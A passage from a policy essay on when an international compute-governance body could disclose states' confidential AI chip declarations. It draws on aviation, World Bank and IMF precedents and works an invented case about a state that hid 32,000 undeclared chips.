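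The safeguards partly failed. Prosecutors showed the film in open court in 2019 to the jury, which acquitted Hill of manslaughter. The police then returned the film but kept copies, which the chief constable accepted was a "serious breach" of the order, according to the High Court's *Senior Coroner for West Sussex v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2022). The court refused the BBC's request for the film after the government's lawyer argued that media organisations could not control its spread online, as 1COR's *David Manknell acts for the AAIB in High Court refusal* (2019) reports. It later refused a request from the coroner investigating the deaths, which UK Inquest Law Blog's *A Coroner may not use protected material from an aircrash investigation* discusses.

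There is little evidence for the "chilling effect" on witnesses that the judges considered obvious. Their 2016 judgment mentions a Canadian appeal in which nobody had substantiated the claim that releasing a cockpit recording would have such an effect. The Supreme Court of Canada also upheld a release, by seven votes to two, in *Canada (Transportation Safety Board) v. Carroll‑Byrne* (2022). Passengers had sued over an accident at Halifax airport, and the aircraft's manufacturer wanted the cockpit voice recording for its defence. Under Canadian law such recordings are secret by default, and anyone who wants one must show that it contains necessary evidence that is not available elsewhere. According to the Commercial Litigation Blog, only the litigants and their experts, consultants, insurers and lawyers could have the recording.

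### Tampering inside the World Bank

An institution's own staff can corrupt its data, as happened with the World Bank's Doing Business ranking of countries. The Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees for their report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*.

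In October 2017 the World Bank's Doing Business team had finished a report that ranked China 85th, down from 78th. The Bank was negotiating with its members for more capital at the time, and Chinese officials had repeatedly complained about the ranking. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked what would happen if the team added Hong Kong's data to China's. China would have risen to 70th. According to the investigators, Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons and looked for another solution. Staff then changed three data points that they thought they could justify, and China ranked 78th again.

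The investigators found undue pressure from both Kim's aides and Georgieva, but no proof that Kim had directly ordered improper changes. They also said their review did not imply that Chinese officials had acted improperly. Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund, wrote in a statement published by the IMF (2021) that she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role.

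Crutsinger and Kurtenbach (2021) report in *IMF backs head Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated* that the Fund's board found the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" that Georgieva had played an improper role. WilmerHale considered its findings well supported. The two conclusions may be compatible, because evidence can be strong without being conclusive. A compute body should set its standard of proof before it has a suspect, or people will think it chose the standard to suit that person.

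Employees knew about the changes long before the public did, but the internal reports came only in June 2020, about 32 months after the changes to China's data (World Bank, 2021). Staff told the investigators that they could not challenge an order from the top without risking their jobs. Machen and colleagues report that during work on the 2020 edition, a manager claimed to have contacts in the ethics office and said he would find out who complained. Many of the rules on changing data were unwritten, so employees could not cite the rule that an order broke.

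The Bank's board released the investigation in September 2021, and management ended the index the same day. Releasing it was a good decision, but an easier one than a compute body would face, because countries' ranks were already public. A report on tampering with Varland's declaration would have to leave out most of the figures.

Openness is also the main safeguard in the index's successor, Business Ready. According to the World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the project publishes all its detailed data so that outsiders can reproduce the results. It also limits who can change data, logs every change and has ethics staff within the team. A compute body can copy the log and the ethics staff, but it cannot publish its detailed data. Sealed declarations would let Varland prove that somebody had altered its entry, but a state whose figures had been altered in its favour would have no reason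 to complain. An outside panel would therefore have to check some entries against the original declarations each year, without warning.

Staff also need somewhere to take complaints. A review that the Fund began after the affair found that its dispute system was generally sound but needed to address fears of retaliation. In IMF (2022), the Fund promised to consider protecting complainants while an investigation is still under way, and to let its ombudsperson and mediator handle claims that managers or board members had put undue influence on staff. Such an office would also have been useful to the dissenting inspectors in the Douma affair.

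### The exceptions compared

| Rules | Wrongdoing or other ground | Who decides | Who may learn what |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data-centre database | no exception of its own; general access laws sometimes let the public interest prevail | officials, then courts | the person who asked gets the record |
| Nuclear agency | non-compliance, or inability to verify | Board of Governors | all members and the UN get a report |
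| Chemical weapons body | release necessary for the treaty, or the state's consent | Council or Conference, unless the state consents | recipients with a need to know get classified data |
| Monetary Fund | false or missing data that the state could have supplied correctly | Executive Board | the public gets the finding but not the data |
| BIS data hub | no public procedure | not applicable | nobody outside the hub's approved recipients |
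| Draft AI treaty | risk of human extinction | director-general | states or the public get "detailed information" |
| Aviation, Annex 13 | any public interest that outweighs the harm | court or designated authority | the requester gets the record, often under conditions |
| Aviation, Annex 19 | suspected serious misconduct, or a need of justice or safety | designated authority | depends on the case |

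The Fund discloses the least about the data and has the widest audience, yet its procedure against Argentina eventually worked. The draft AI treaty goes furthest in the other direction, letting one person decide to disclose on a vague ground with no limit on detail. None of the rules in the table properly covers a company that deceives its own state. The rules for existing bodies that collect data from states also lack an independent route for disclosing staff misconduct, which is a serious gap because those bodies are the least likely to disclose it themselves.

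### A gap of 60,000 chips

Suppose Meridia, another invented state, declares 200,000 chips. Its data centres draw 390 MW, enough for 260,000 chips at 1.5 kW each. The estimate from exporters' records is also about 260,000. The secretariat thinks each estimate could be off by 20,000 in either direction.

Even at the low end, 40,000 chips are missing, a fifth of what Meridia declared. But the margin of error covers only the mistakes the analysts thought of. Several innocent explanations are possible, though most account for only one of the two estimates.

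| Explanation | Fits the shipping records? | Fits the power records? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips broke, or left the country again | yes | no |
| Chips are still in boxes | yes | no |
| Each chip draws 1.95 kilowatts instead of 1.5 | no | yes |
| Ordinary servers use some of the power | no | yes |
| The declaration is older than the records | yes | yes |
| A company hid chips from the government | yes | yes |
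| The government hid chips | yes | yes |

Meridia could be innocent for two reasons at once, such as a warehouse full of chips and a hot climate that requires more cooling. That is less likely than either reason alone, but it happens.

A rough calculation shows that such a gap justifies a question from the secretariat but not an accusation. Suppose that one declaration in ten hides chips on this scale, that these false declarations show a gap 80% of the time, and that honest declarations show one 10% of the time. Among 1,000 declarations, the 100 false ones would produce 80 gaps and the 900 honest ones would produce 90. The chance that a declaration with a gap is false would then be 80 ÷ 170, or about 47%.

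The case could then proceed as follows.

1. **Internal check, one week.** A second analyst repeats the estimate without seeing the first result.
2. **Private query, 30 days.** The secretariat tells Meridia the size of the gap and asks it to explain, but does not hand over the exporters' records. It also asks Meridia to preserve its own records and arranges an early visit, because a month is long enough to move a lot of chips.
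3. **Reconciliation, two weeks.** Meridia proves that 15,000 chips arrived after the date of its declaration and that it had re-exported 5,000 others. The shipping estimate falls to 240,000. Without the late arrivals the power draw falls to 367.5 MW, and a meter at a declared site shows 1.6 kilowatts per chip, which gives about 230,000. With the same margin of 20,000, both estimates are still too high for the declaration.
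4. **Inspection, two weeks.** The secretariat chooses buildings with unexplained power use. In one of them, inspectors count 32,000 undeclared chips that were there on the date of the declaration.
5. **Independent panel, two weeks.** The panel sees the full file and asks who knew. If a company hid the chips, the case goes back to Meridia's regulator and stays private. If Meridia's customs office had a list of them, Meridia could have reported them, and the declaration was its own fault.
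6. **Board decision, two weeks.** Meridia may speak but not vote.
7. **Public finding.** The board announces that Meridia declared between 10% and 20% fewer chips than it had. The true figure is 32,000 ÷ 232,000, or about 14%. The announcement leaves out the building, its owner and the count.

This takes about three months, far less time than the Fund needed to censure Argentina. If Meridia refused the inspection, the board could announce only that it was unable to verify the declaration, as the nuclear agency's board can. That statement would be fair and would put pressure on Meridia without accusing it of lying.

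If inspectors found only ordinary servers in the building, the body should close the file without an announcement. But if somebody had leaked the query, the body would owe Meridia a public statement that it had resolved the matter.

### No exceptions, narrow exceptions or a broad override

In a body that checks an agreement, a confidentiality rule without exceptions would protect cheating states as well as honest ones, and the honest ones would have little reason to stay. Such a rule could work for a body that only publishes statistics. Some people would reject exceptions in both cases, because an unconditional promise is easy to understand and every exception gives the next applicant something to argue from. The Shoreham film partly supports this worry, since a broadcaster and a coroner went to court for it after the police did. The judges refused both, so the exception did not widen in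 law, although the police kept copies.

When the exceptions to confidentiality are narrow and listed, a state can read before it joins exactly what could lead to disclosure of its information. A state that reports honestly and lets inspectors in has little to fear from these exceptions. But drafters can overlook cases. The chemical weapons rules have no procedure for an inspector who believes that an official report is wrong, and amending a treaty to add one can take years.

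A broad public-interest override would cover cases that nobody foresaw. Its supporters can point to aviation, where Annex 13 already had a balancing test in 2001. But in the British and Canadian cases, judges independent of both sides applied the test. A compute body has no such court, so its governing board would probably favor whichever side had more allies on it. Even good courts are hard to predict. The British judges distinguished the Shoreham film from the voice recordings that airlines must make, while the Canadian judges released one such recording. A state deciding whether to report would have to guess how a future board will understand the public interest, and a cautious government would assume that the board will disclose its data.

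Narrow exceptions therefore suit a compute body best, with one clause for emergencies. If there is an immediate danger to life, the director-general could warn the people at risk, but could give them only the details they need. The independent panel would review the warning within a week and publish a correction if it was wrong.
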